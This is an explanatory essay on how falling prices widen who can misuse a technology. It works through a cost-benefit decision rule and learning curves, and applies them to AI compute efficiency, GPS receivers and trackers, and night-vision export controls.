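# When falling costs, not new capabilities, change who can misuse AI

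## How price enters a threat model

Many technologies that people can misuse start out expensive. Armed forces had satellite navigation, night-vision equipment and remotely piloted aircraft long before most private buyers could afford them, and only a handful of companies could pay to train the first large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Prices then fell, at very different speeds. Each drop brought in new buyers, most but not all of them harmless. The number of people able to do a particular kind of damage can therefore grow for years without any new invention.

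A threat model states who might do harm, by what route, with what resources, and what stops them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes threat modeling in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) as working out in advance how different kinds of attacker might use advanced AI and tracing the route from the AI model to the harm. In its guide to computer attacks, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum asks companies to write down which tools, skills and resources they assume an attack requires, and how able they assume the attackers are, from novices to highly skilled and well-funded teams. It also asks them to identify the steps that give attackers the most trouble and to revise the model as evidence comes in. The Forum's reasons for revision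 are mostly new developments, such as new techniques and new criminal uses of AI. A change in price alone should also be a reason, since it changes who can afford an attack even when the techniques stay the same.

*Automation is Magic* (2022), a Pluralistic blog essay that touches on the economics of security, describes a safe that would cost $1,000,000 in bribes, tools and logistics to break into, so it is good enough protection for anything worth less than that. In a hypothetical extension of this example, the safe holds jewellery worth $400,000, and $900,000 of the burglar's costs go on one specialised drill. If the price of the drill later falls to $90,000, the whole job costs $190,000. The owner's threat model, which assumed that nobody would spend a million dollars to steal $400,000, is then out of date, even though the safe, the jewellery and the drill have not changed.

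### The decision rule

The owner's reasoning works for harms of many kinds. An actor attempts a harm when

p × V > c + k

where p is the probability of success, V is the value of success to the actor, c is the price of the tool, and k is all other costs: skill, materials, and the risk of capture. Give the burglar a 60% chance of success and the expected haul is 0.6 × $400,000, or $240,000. That is far below the original bill and $50,000 above the new one. Dividing both sides by p gives the same test in another form. The value of a success has to exceed the cost per success, meaning total spending on all attempts, failures included, divided by the number that succeed.

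Economists have reasoned about offenders this way at least since Gary Becker's chapter *Crime and Punishment* (1974). An offender's gains need not be money; they can include the suffering of a hated victim. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) applied the idea to computer security through an analogy with fishing. An economist explaining why someone fishes would ask how hard the fish are to catch and what buyers pay for them. The safety of the fish depends on how many people find fishing worthwhile and on what rods, lines and nets they can get. Cheaper nets therefore put the fish at greater risk, even if the fish themselves have not changed.

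Schechter and Smith also model a thief who uses one undisclosed software flaw against many victims. The expected profit from each theft is the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the penalty. The flaw's total value is that profit divided by the probability that any one use will expose the flaw to defenders. If that probability is one in ten, the thief can expect about ten thefts, so a tool may be profitable even if it costs more than a single theft brings in. V therefore has to include the value of everything that one purchase makes possible.

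Costs are also easy to undercount. In Cormac Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an attack makes sense for a criminal only if the average gain exceeds the average cost. The gain is averaged over failures as well as successes, and the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into cash. Herley argues against treating online attacks as free. If they were, criminals would attack every target continuously, and there would be far more spam than there is.

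The rule fits thieves best. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, but they exempt terrorists from this assumption. When the motive is political or personal, V has no market price, and the attacker may value success so highly that almost any cost seems worth paying. Price therefore affects both whether an attack is worthwhile and whether the attacker can raise the money for it, but for the most determined attackers only the second limit remains.

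A price cut can also have an outsized effect on how many groups can afford something. To continue the invented example, a cut from $1,000,000 to $190,000 could raise the number of gangs in a city that can pay from three to 60.

| | Old drill price | New drill price |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| Whole job | $1,000,000 | $190,000 |
| Expected haul | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Gangs able to pay | 3 | 60 |
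| Gangs able to pay and likely to profit | 0 | 60 |

In this example, which uses made-up budgets, a tenfold fall in the price of the drill means twenty times as many gangs can pay. In a real case, the multiple depends on how many actors have budgets between the old total cost and the new one, which is usually the hardest number to find. If every gang in the city had either $5 million or $5,000, the same price cut would not let any more gangs pay.

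In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, Sytsma (2026) models the same process for AI. Actors compare what a capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors have a reason to acquire it, even if government policies stay the same.

### When the tool is not what stops people

The drill made up 90% of the burglar's original costs. Suppose it had instead made up 5% of a $1,000,000 total, with the rest going to an insider's bribe, forged papers and a getaway. Making the drill free would save only $50,000, and a gang that could not raise $1,000,000 probably could not raise $950,000 either. If the tool accounts for a share s of the total cost and its price falls by a factor of m, the new total is 1 − s(1 − 1/m) times the old one. After a tenfold fall in the drill's price, the burglar still pays 95.5% of the original total when s is 0.05,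 but only 19% when s is 0.9. Judging how much a reported price drop matters therefore requires an estimate of s.

An actor's binding constraint is the input whose scarcity stops them, and making other inputs cheaper changes little while it holds. Herley's example is the trade in stolen bank passwords. Passwords are easy to steal in bulk, but banks can reverse most transfers once they notice the fraud. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who accept a reversible transfer from the victim's account and send the money on by an irreversible route, often without understanding what they are part of. A mule can be used only once or twice before the transactions start to bounce. The supply of mules limits the business, so halving the cost of stealing passwords would do little for thieves. This limit would also explain why stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

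Reasoning from cost shares assumes that the other costs stay the same, but a cheap tool sometimes replaces them. If the new drill were quiet and simple enough that the burglar no longer needed the insider, a purchase worth 5% of the budget would remove a large part of the remaining 95%. This is the usual worry about AI, which may replace expertise that an attacker would otherwise have to hire or spend years acquiring. A tool's share of the budget is a good guide only after someone has checked how far the tool can replace each of the other inputs.

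Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with an AI system over what they could do without it. In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum measures uplift against the other resources a person already has, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides little. Uplift can be measured with a randomised trial. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, 157 participants worked through cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026 so that researchers could estimate what access to AI adds for lower-skilled attackers. Random assignment matters because, if participants chose for themselves, the keener or better-trained ones might be more likely to use the AI.

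In the decision rule, uplift raises p or lowers k, while a price cut lowers c. A trial with 157 people can estimate how much each person gains, but not how many people could pay for the same help outside the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber guide leaves open how to treat uplift that is modest for each novice but adds up across a whole population, compared with uplift that lets one actor mount a very large attack. Price matters greatly in the population case, but a small improvement would get the same trial score whether it cost $50,000 or $5 per person.

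### Learning curves

How fast c falls is partly predictable. For many products the unit cost drops by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve. The aerospace engineer Theodore Wright described it for aeroplanes in 1936, and the usual formula carries Wright's name:

c(x) = c1·x^(−b)

Here c1 is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction saved per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. At that rate, after ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold increase in units made, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting value. Later doublings come more slowly because each requires making as many new units as have been made so far.

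Solar panels are the standard example of a product that gets cheaper as more of it is made. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* (2023) puts their learning rate, the fall in price with each doubling of installed capacity, at 20%, an average over several studies. It also reports that the price fell 99.6%, from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. Installed capacity doubled almost 21 times over that period, which works out to nearer 24% per doubling, so the 20% is approximate. Many products, including bicycles, fridges and coal power plants, do not get exponentially cheaper as production grows.

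The main alternative to Wright's law ignores production and assumes that cost falls at a steady rate over time, c(t) = c0·e^(−rt), where c0 is the starting cost and r is the rate of decline. Researchers call this a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It implies that a product keeps getting cheaper even if nobody makes it, whereas under Wright's law its cost would stop falling.

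Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy equipment and beer, with 10 to 39 years of annual data on each. For every year the data allowed, they fitted each formula only to earlier data, forecast the costs that followed and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. One formula, which combined time and cumulative production, fit past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it. Of the rest, Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas, so which product is being forecast matters more than which formula is used.

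Wright's law and Moore's law nearly tied because cumulative production had grown at a roughly steady percentage rate in almost all 62 cases. If total output doubles every two years, a 20% fall per doubling is the same as a 20% fall every two years, so curve-fitting cannot tell the two laws apart. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found much the same for 51 products. They also gave Wright's law the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. For forecasting what something will cost in five years if present trends continue, they judge Moore's law just as good and more convenient. Wright's law is the better choice for estimating how a policy would change the price, provided that production really causes the fall.

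It is hard to tell whether costs fall because producers learn from making more. Matt Clancy writes in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that costs would fall steadily with each doubling of cumulative production whether learning caused all of the progress or none of it. Falling costs could also be the cause of higher production, since cheaper goods sell in larger numbers. The best evidence for learning comes from the Second World War, when military need, not low prices, set the demand for weapons. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that costs fell faster as wartime production surged and more slowly after the orders stopped.

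If production drives a technology's price down, ordinary customers pay for most of the fall, and people who intend to misuse the technology benefit from the lower price. A restriction that shrinks the legitimate market would slow the fall for everyone, which would also hurt legitimate buyers. If the price falls with time regardless of production, a restriction can keep particular people from buying but won't slow the fall. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that rates vary a great deal across 53 technologies, so an analyst cannot assume that the rate for solar applies to another product.

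### Cheaper capabilities, dearer frontier

AI adds a complication because it is getting both cheaper and more expensive. A fixed capability is one level of performance followed over time, and it gets cheaper to reach. Recognising images with 93% accuracy is an example. Frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date, get more expensive, and the standard they set keeps moving.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023; shorter peer-reviewed version, 2025) explains the falling cost of a given level of AI performance in two steps. Better hardware provides more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation, so the gains multiply. The paper cites estimates that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years and that the computing needed to train an image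 classifier to a given accuracy halves every nine months. Together those rates would halve the cost about every six and a half months, or cut it about 160-fold in four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop, which is close enough to suggest that the model is about right on the mechanism.

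An improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability as its cost falls. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Pilz and colleagues follow three actors who each hold their spending constant: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual with very little. "Capability X" appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At the start nobody can reach it. The large investor reaches it after one round of efficiency gains, the company after two, and the individual after three. By then the large investor has moved well beyond X and may have found a Capability Y that nobody had seen before.

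Large investors put the savings from cheaper training, and a great deal more money, into bigger models to stay ahead. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, roughly twenty times as much. Over the same period, matching the older model became cheaper. Mosaic said in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price.

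Most misuse requires a model that is good enough for the task, not the best one available, so older frontier capabilities are the ones to watch. Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers' stronger models could still help defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers using weaker models exploit them. This depends on defenders using the adaptation buffer, the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. They doubt that this works in every domain, because even a very good protein-prediction model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat worse one.

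Their example also assumes that each actor can use only the models it trains, which, as they acknowledge, leaves out the easiest route to a capability. A person with a small budget can rent a developer's model or download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can run outside the developer's control. That person has no training bill, so c is just the price of running the model, which depends on how many tokens the task takes. A token is the unit of text, about three quarters of a word, that developers use to measure and price the use of language models.

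## GPS: a military service that became a cheap chip

A person who buys a satellite navigation receiver, like a person who rents an AI model, does not pay for the most expensive part of the system. The US Department of Defense paid for that part of the Global Positioning System (GPS), spending more than $10 billion over two decades by 1995. The system's 24 satellites broadcast precise time signals. A receiver measures how long the signals from four satellites take to arrive, converts the delays into distances, and calculates its latitude, longitude, altitude and the exact time. Because receivers do not transmit anything back, an additional user costs the Air Force nothing, and the Air Force has no practical way to charge users.

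The Pentagon wanted GPS mainly to deliver weapons accurately and to replace many separate military navigation systems. In 1983, the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into its airspace, killing 269 people. President Reagan then offered GPS to civil aircraft once the system was working. That left the Pentagon with a signal that anyone on Earth, including enemies, could use.

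### Holding back the best accuracy

The satellites broadcast a precise signal, which the military could encrypt, and a coarser one for everybody else. The Pentagon could also deliberately make the coarse signal worse with a feature called Selective Availability, which made the clocks jitter at random and added small errors to the orbital data the satellites broadcast.

Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, a RAND study for the White House science office, give figures for how much Selective Availability reduced GPS accuracy. Ordinary errors, mostly from the upper atmosphere, came to about 8.1 metres in the measured distance to a satellite, and Selective Availability contributed another 24 metres. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total was √(24² + 8.1²), or 25.3 metres. The geometry of the satellites roughly doubled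 that error on the ground, and doubling it again gives the radius that contains about 95% of readings, which was about 100 metres with Selective Availability on and 32 metres with it off. In terms of the decision rule, the policy tried to lower the chance of success for attackers who needed precision, without changing the price of the tool.

The Pentagon switched on Selective Availability, which degraded the civilian GPS signal, in March 1990. That August Iraq invaded Kuwait, and American forces preparing to fight in a desert with few landmarks had very few military receivers. The Pentagon bought about 10,000 civilian sets from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems. Soldiers taped some of them to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels. Close to 90% of the receivers in the war were commercial models, so degrading the civilian signal would have degraded the Americans' own navigation.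 The government therefore switched Selective Availability off for the war, the first large one in which it could have handicapped an enemy, and did not restore it until July 1991.

Civilians were also learning to remove the errors themselves with a technique called differential GPS. An operator puts a receiver at a precisely surveyed spot. The receiver compares its true distance from each satellite with the distance the signal implies, and the difference is the error in that satellite's signal at that moment. A transmitter broadcasts the corrections to other receivers in the region, which subtract them. Because the errors are almost the same for nearby receivers, this removes the deliberate errors and many of the natural ones. Accuracy improved to better than ten metres, and to centimetres with further processing. The extra equipment typically cost several hundred dollars.

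Other parts of the same government were among the biggest adopters of this technique. The Coast Guard was building a differential network to guide ships into harbour with errors of ten metres or less. The Federal Aviation Administration planned a national network for aircraft, at a projected cost of $400–500 million. Its corrected civilian signal would be more accurate than the encrypted signal reserved for the armed forces.

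Pace and colleagues also asked how much protection Selective Availability gave against hostile armies. They modelled several kinds of weapon that a poorer state might guide by satellite, and found that in most cases the degraded signal supplied most of the benefit. An enemy benefited mainly from having a free worldwide signal, and the last 70 metres of accuracy mattered only in some attacks. Even so, they advised against turning Selective Availability off at once. Once many civilians depended on the better signal, a government might find it politically hard to turn the feature back on in a crisis. They first wanted talks with allies and working methods of jamming GPS in a particular war zone.

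A 1996 presidential directive set out to end the degrading of civilian GPS signals by 2006, with yearly reviews from 2000, according to the government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points* (2000). President Clinton ended it after the first review, promising civilians accuracy up to ten times better from midnight on 1 May (*Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, 2000). Afterwards, 95% of positions were expected to be accurate to within 12 metres, compared with 100 before, according to Via Satellite's trade-press report *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000). In 2007 President Bush agreed to stop buying satellites that could degrade the signal, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007).

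### What a receiver cost, and who turned up

Pace and colleagues collected prices as GPS was becoming a consumer product. The last row of the table comes from *Worlds Smallest GPS Trackers and More* (2020), a guide by Murray Associates, a consultancy that sells protection against surveillance. The guide's remark that almost anyone who wants to track you can afford to is partly a sales pitch, but the price it lists came from Amazon.

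| Date | Price | What the price bought | Typical buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about $30,000 | A surveying system | Surveyors, customers since the mid-1980s |
| 1995 | $700 | A navigation unit | Private pilots and boat owners |
| 1995 | $300 | A basic consumer receiver | Hikers and anglers |
| 1996 | $350–$500 | A factory option in a Lincoln Continental | Luxury-car buyers |
| 2020 | $25.88, plus 33–65 cents a day | A tracker that reports where it is | Anyone who wants to follow a car or a person |

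These are retail prices for different products, not adjusted for inflation, so they do not track the price of a fixed capability. The price fell from $300 to $25.88, or about 9% a year over 25 years, but the later product does more. It finds its position more accurately than a receiver could in 1995 and sends that position to its owner. The owner pays $120 to $237 a year for the connection, several times the price of the device.

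The fall was also uneven. Hardware for car navigation was getting about 30% cheaper each year in the mid-1990s. If the $300 receiver had followed that path until 2020, it would have cost four cents. But a finished product still needs a case, a battery and a shop, and their costs don't fall the way those of electronics do. In 1995 the US GPS Industry Council, a manufacturers' association, forecast that bare modules for building into other products would sell for an average of $50 in 2000. Its forecasts of consumer and car sales for that year work out at about 14 million units. The White House, in *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), counted only a little over 4 million GPS users worldwide, so the manufacturers were probably too hopeful about price, volume or both.

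Misuse of GPS came later than legitimate use. Pace and colleagues expected criminals, who had quickly adopted pagers and mobile phones, to experiment with GPS as equipment got cheaper, probably for smuggling. In November 2008 ten members of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, crossed the sea to Mumbai and killed 166 people. Indian investigators found GPS receivers among their equipment. The group had also given its men months of training, weapons, and handlers who directed them by phone. A receiver costing ten times as much would hardly have stopped an operation on that scale, and even the degraded signal of the 1990s would have brought a boat to the right stretch of coast. GPS made the voyage easier, but there is little reason to think its price decided whether the attack happened.

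Price mattered more for small private wrongs. Gallagher (2012), in *GPS Tracking, USA*, described posing as a suspicious wife and emailing 20 American private investigators to ask what they would charge to monitor a husband's car for two weeks. Sixteen replied, and only one refused outright on legal grounds. Most said they would do it if the wife's name was on the car's title. A jealous spouse has a modest budget and modest V, so a drop from thousands of dollars to a few hundred, and then to $26, can determine whether they track their partner.

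### A limit on speed and height

Until 1991 most American GPS equipment needed an individual licence for export. The Commerce Department then separated civilian from military receivers. Companies could export civilian ones freely, while military receivers, encryption devices and jam-resistant antennas remained under strict control. The share of products that could ship without an individual licence rose to about 80%, and exports grew to nearly half of manufacturers' sales.

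One performance restriction on civilian technology survived this easing. American rules classed a receiver as a munition if it was designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) and at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) or more. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries, later set its own limit at 600 metres a second. Manufacturers comply by making ordinary receivers stop giving a position beyond the limit.

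An airliner cruises at around 250 metres a second at a height of 11 or 12 kilometres, so it never comes near the threshold, and neither does a car or a hiker. A ballistic missile has to fly much faster. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, an object thrown a distance R needs a speed of at least √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a range of 300 kilometres that is about 1,700 metres a second. The gap between legitimate and dangerous use stays wide because a missile can't cover that distance at a lower speed. The legitimate users most affected have been people who fly research balloons, because some manufacturers' receivers stop working above a certain height, whatever their speed.

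A falling price doesn't weaken this kind of rule because, like the capability thresholds that AI companies now set, it depends on what a product can do, not what it costs. But it covers only some of the dangerous uses. A state able to build its own receivers can ignore it. Cruise missiles and satellite-guided drones usually fly well below the speed limit, and Pace and colleagues thought cruise missiles would be the most significant future threat from hostile use of GPS.

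### What it costs to follow someone

The threat models so far involve a weak actor who becomes able to afford something. Police forces, by contrast, could always follow a suspect, but they could not afford to follow very many.

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates the hourly cost of different surveillance methods. An FBI agent costs about $131,000 a year including benefits, or $50 an hour. Following a car secretly takes about five agents in five cars, to cover every direction the suspect might turn. At $5 an hour to run each car, that costs $275 an hour. With a radio beeper on the suspect's car, two agents in one car can do the job, but they must stay within a few miles of the signal. A GPS tracker needs two agents for two hours, one hour to install it and one to remove it, plus a $40 monthly service fee, for a total of $240. Police can also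 ask a phone company where a customer's phone is, though fees varied widely between companies.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper and one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company | $1.25–$5.21 | $0.04–$4.17 | $30–$2,800 |

A police force could track 770 suspects by GPS for four weeks for the cost of following one by car. The estimates leave out equipment because police reuse it in many cases. Police Chief Magazine's *New Surveillance Tools Make Police Work Safer and More Efficient* puts the price of one popular tracker at about $450. Even if police used the tracker for only one case, the four-week total would be $690, about a hundredth of the cost of using a beeper. The calculation also omits the time officers spend studying the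 results, which grows with the number of people they track, so some of the labour of following people has been replaced by the labour of reading maps.

In United States v. Jones, decided by the Supreme Court in 2012, police had put a GPS tracker on a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, but they gave different reasons. Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the device. Justice Alito, joined by three others, focused on how long the tracking lasted. In the past, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car for four weeks would have taken a large team and several vehicles, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.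 Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices held the view that it can invade privacy even on public roads.

Alito's opinion gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule that a court could apply. A new technique would invade a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cost a tenth as much as the old one or less. The rule fits the earlier cases. In 1983 the Court allowed police to track a beeper along public roads, and following a suspect with five cars costs only about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper. GPS tracking is cheaper than the five cars by well over a factor of ten.

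Bankston and Soltani admit that their tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. They compare each technique with the previous generation, so three successive inventions, each a quarter of the price of the last, would cut the cost 64-fold without any of them crossing the threshold. To avoid a similar result with phones, they treat phone tracking and GPS as a single generation and compare both with the beeper. A judge would have to make that kind of choice in every case. An older objection, which the Court raised in the 1983 case, is that the Constitution does not forbid the police to be efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficiency, and that only a sudden, radical growth in police power calls for new legal limits.

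In *Search and Seizure Budgets*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023) propose a more direct substitute for the lost expense, which is to cap how many searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period. The cap would restore the limit that payroll costs used to impose, and it would not need recalculating whenever a device got cheaper. Automatic cameras have increased the need for such a limit. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes a private network, Flock Safety, that scans 20 billion vehicles a month into a searchable national database. At that volume, the cost of recording one more car is close to zero.

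### Did the falling price do the work?

The police estimates suggest that GPS made surveillance cheaper mainly by saving labour. Agents accounted for $250 of the $275 hourly cost of a five-car team. Free beepers would have saved almost nothing, since the agents still had to follow. A GPS tracker replaced most of the agents and so removed almost all of the old cost. It could do this because it reported its position over a network that other customers were already paying for. Without cheap mobile data, someone would have had to retrieve the device to read it.

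Among ordinary buyers, the evidence that price drove sales is better but still mixed. Manufacturers in the United States and Japan told Pace and colleagues that reaching certain prices mattered more to their sales than signal accuracy. The consultants Booz Allen & Hamilton, however, predicted that ending Selective Availability would raise the North American market for 1994–2004 from $42 billion to $64 billion. In economic terms, the manufacturers expected buyers to move along the demand curve as prices fell, while the consultants expected better accuracy to shift the whole curve. Accuracy improved in 2000 while prices were also falling, so total sales afterwards cannot show which mattered more.

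Some groups bought GPS equipment before it was cheap. Surveyors bought it in the 1980s, when only a few satellites were in orbit, because it let them do a job for a fifth to a tenth of the usual cost. Japanese drivers bought 159,000 navigation sets in 1993, three times the previous year's number, but luxury-car owners in the United States were only beginning to take an interest in 1995. Most Japanese streets have no names, and digital maps already covered all the country's roads. American drivers could find an address with a paper map, and digital street maps existed only for California and a few cities. The lack of digital maps was part of what held many Americans back.

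Through 1995, the US government spent about $4.9 billion building and launching the GPS satellites. Divided among the 4 million users of 2000, that is roughly $1,200 each, four times the price of a basic receiver in 1995. A company that had to recover its costs would have charged for the signal, and many hikers and private investigators would not have used it. The falling price of receivers determined when each group could start using GPS, but only because the government had already covered the largest cost. Commercial demand then drove most of the move to smaller, cheaper receivers, which soldiers could buy too. Military sales made up $30 million of the $510 million equipment market in 1993.

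The United States could have kept the civilian signal to itself, though probably not for long. Russia already had a similar system, GLONASS, and Pace and colleagues warned that charging for GPS or running it unreliably would give other countries a reason to build their own.

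## Night vision: an advantage that export controls preserved for longer

An extra GPS user costs the Pentagon nothing, because every receiver uses the same satellites. Night vision has no such shared part. Each user needs a separate device, so a government that controls the devices has some control over who can see in the dark.

Most night vision relies on two technologies. One is the image intensifier, which amplifies faint light from the moon, the stars and the upper atmosphere. The light enters a vacuum tube and strikes a thin coating, the photocathode, which releases electrons. An electric field drives them into a glass disc less than half a millimetre thick, with millions of tiny channels through it. Each electron knocks more electrons off the channel walls, and about a thousand come out for every one that went in. They hit a phosphor screen, which displays a much brighter copy of the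 scene. According to Exosens' *Night Vision and Image Intensifiers market* (2023), a trade article by the company behind Photonis tubes, two AA batteries are more than enough for a week of night operations.

A thermal camera detects the heat objects give off, so it needs no light. It can pick out a person through smoke, but it can't show a recognisable face or see through window glass. The most sensitive models chill their sensors to below freezing and can show from 300 metres away whether someone is holding a gun, according to the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2006) by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports. Uncooled cameras work at room temperature and are smaller, cheaper and less sensitive.

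### What the Pentagon was protecting

Early image intensifiers needed an infrared lamp to light the scene and were too bulky for combat. American forces got practical ones during the Vietnam War. After the Gulf War of 1991, former Navy Secretary John Lehman told Congress that attacking at night had given the United States a huge early advantage, because other countries' defences were at a tenth of their daytime strength after dark.

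Two agencies protect that advantage by licensing exports. The State Department handles equipment designed for military use, whatever the destination. The Commerce Department handles dual-use products, which have both civilian and military buyers, and weighs the country, the customer and the purpose. Regulators originally sorted tubes into generations, based mainly on the materials inside. First-generation tubes need about half the light of a full moon, and most can be exported without a licence. Third-generation tubes work in much darker conditions and always need one.

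Regulators later switched to a figure of merit, which is a tube's signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by its resolution, and restricted exports of tubes with high scores. A tube with a ratio of 25 that resolves 64 line pairs per millimetre scores 1,600. According to Exosens, a tube scoring 2,400 is barely better on brighter nights, but on the darkest nights it lets a soldier detect and identify things from over 45% further away. A foreign army limited to the lower score is therefore at a disadvantage mainly on very dark nights.

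### Why one technology got cheap and the other didn't

The industry attributes the price of the best tubes to how very few companies can make them. Exosens counts three top manufacturers: L3Harris and Elbit's American subsidiary in the United States, and Photonis in Europe. It rates Russian and Chinese tubes lower for performance and reliability. The hardest part of manufacturing is yield, the share of tubes good enough to sell, and a newcomer would have to invest heavily and wait many years for a return.

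Exosens gains if customers believe this, but the American figures also support it. The Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed 45 companies for its *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012). Three of them made tubes and 29 made uncooled thermal cameras. *Characterization of domestic and foreign image intensifier tubes* (Bender, Wood and colleagues, 2013) describes a less exclusive business, with major manufacturers and customers across five continents. Both accounts can be right if many factories can make a usable tube but only a few can make an excellent one.

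Until 1999, every uncooled thermal sensor came from the United States. Companies in France and elsewhere then started making them in volume, and within about four years they had 22% of the market. American manufacturers told the bureau that these larger foreign production runs were pushing prices down. Civilian customers, including factories, fire brigades and car makers, bought 53% of the uncooled equipment that American companies made.

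Price records for both technologies are patchy. In 2018 American officials put the cost of older military headsets at about $3,000 each, according to The New York Times. In 2014 FLIR and Seek Thermal released thermal cameras that plug into a phone and cost a few hundred dollars. The two products do different jobs, and the phone attachment would make a poor weapon sight, so the comparison shows only how low prices had gone in each market.

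| | Image intensifiers | Uncooled thermal cameras |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | Some moonlight or starlight | A difference in temperature |
| What they do best | Showing faces and detail | Finding people in total darkness or smoke |
| American manufacturers in 2010 | 3 (tubes) | 8 (sensors), 29 (cameras) |
| Devices sold by surveyed companies in 2010 | about 123,000 | about 198,000 |
| Example of a price | $3,000, older military headset, 2018 | A few hundred dollars, phone attachment, 2014 |

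Higher civilian sales alone may not explain why thermal cameras got cheap. In 2010 the surveyed companies sold only about 1.6 times as many uncooled cameras as image-intensifier devices, and on an ordinary learning curve that gap would explain only a small difference in price. Hunters also bought both kinds of device. Manufacturing methods probably matter more. Factories build uncooled sensors on silicon wafers, much as they build other chips, while every intensifier is a separate vacuum tube with a fragile coating inside.

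No cheap electronic substitute for the tube appeared either. The low-light electronic cameras that the United States exported in 2010 averaged about $30,000 each. In 2023, according to Exosens, the best low-light camera chips barely worked in light dimmer than a full moon behind clouds, while the best tubes worked under overcast starlight.

### Nine frames a second

Under American rules, a thermal camera that records fewer than nine frames a second can be exported without a licence in most cases, but one that records 30 or 60 needs one. FLIR's *As far as 30 fps vs. 9 fps video rates are concerned* gives this as the reason the company sells "slow video" and "fast video" versions.

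The frame-rate limit matters when something is moving. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 1.9 metres between frames at nine frames a second, and 28 centimetres at 60 frames a second. The low frame rate makes it hard to aim at the car or to drive using the camera image. It hardly affects someone inspecting a boiler or looking for a sentry who is standing still.

The GPS speed limit worked because almost no civilian travels as fast as a missile. But drivers and firefighters want smooth video from thermal cameras for the same reason soldiers do, so limiting the frame rate cuts into legitimate sales. Other measures are no better at separating civilian from military users. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in its 2012 assessment that neither the number of pixels in an uncooled sensor nor the generation of an image-intensifier tube indicates a military use.

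American companies bore most of the cost of the controls. European manufacturers could ship thermal cameras to each other's countries and to several allies without individual licences, and China required no licence for dual-use models. American exports of uncooled equipment fell from $54.6 million in 2001 to $19.7 million in 2005, while the industry's total exports grew. Some companies moved production abroad or considered doing so.

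In 2009 the Commerce Department, citing the growing number of foreign suppliers, removed the licence requirement for exporting some complete cameras to 36 countries (Federal Register, 2009). The change covered cameras with up to 111,000 pixels and 60 frames a second, and exporters had to report their sales twice a year. The following year, American exports of dual-use uncooled cameras rose 68%, although recovery from the recession may explain some of the increase.

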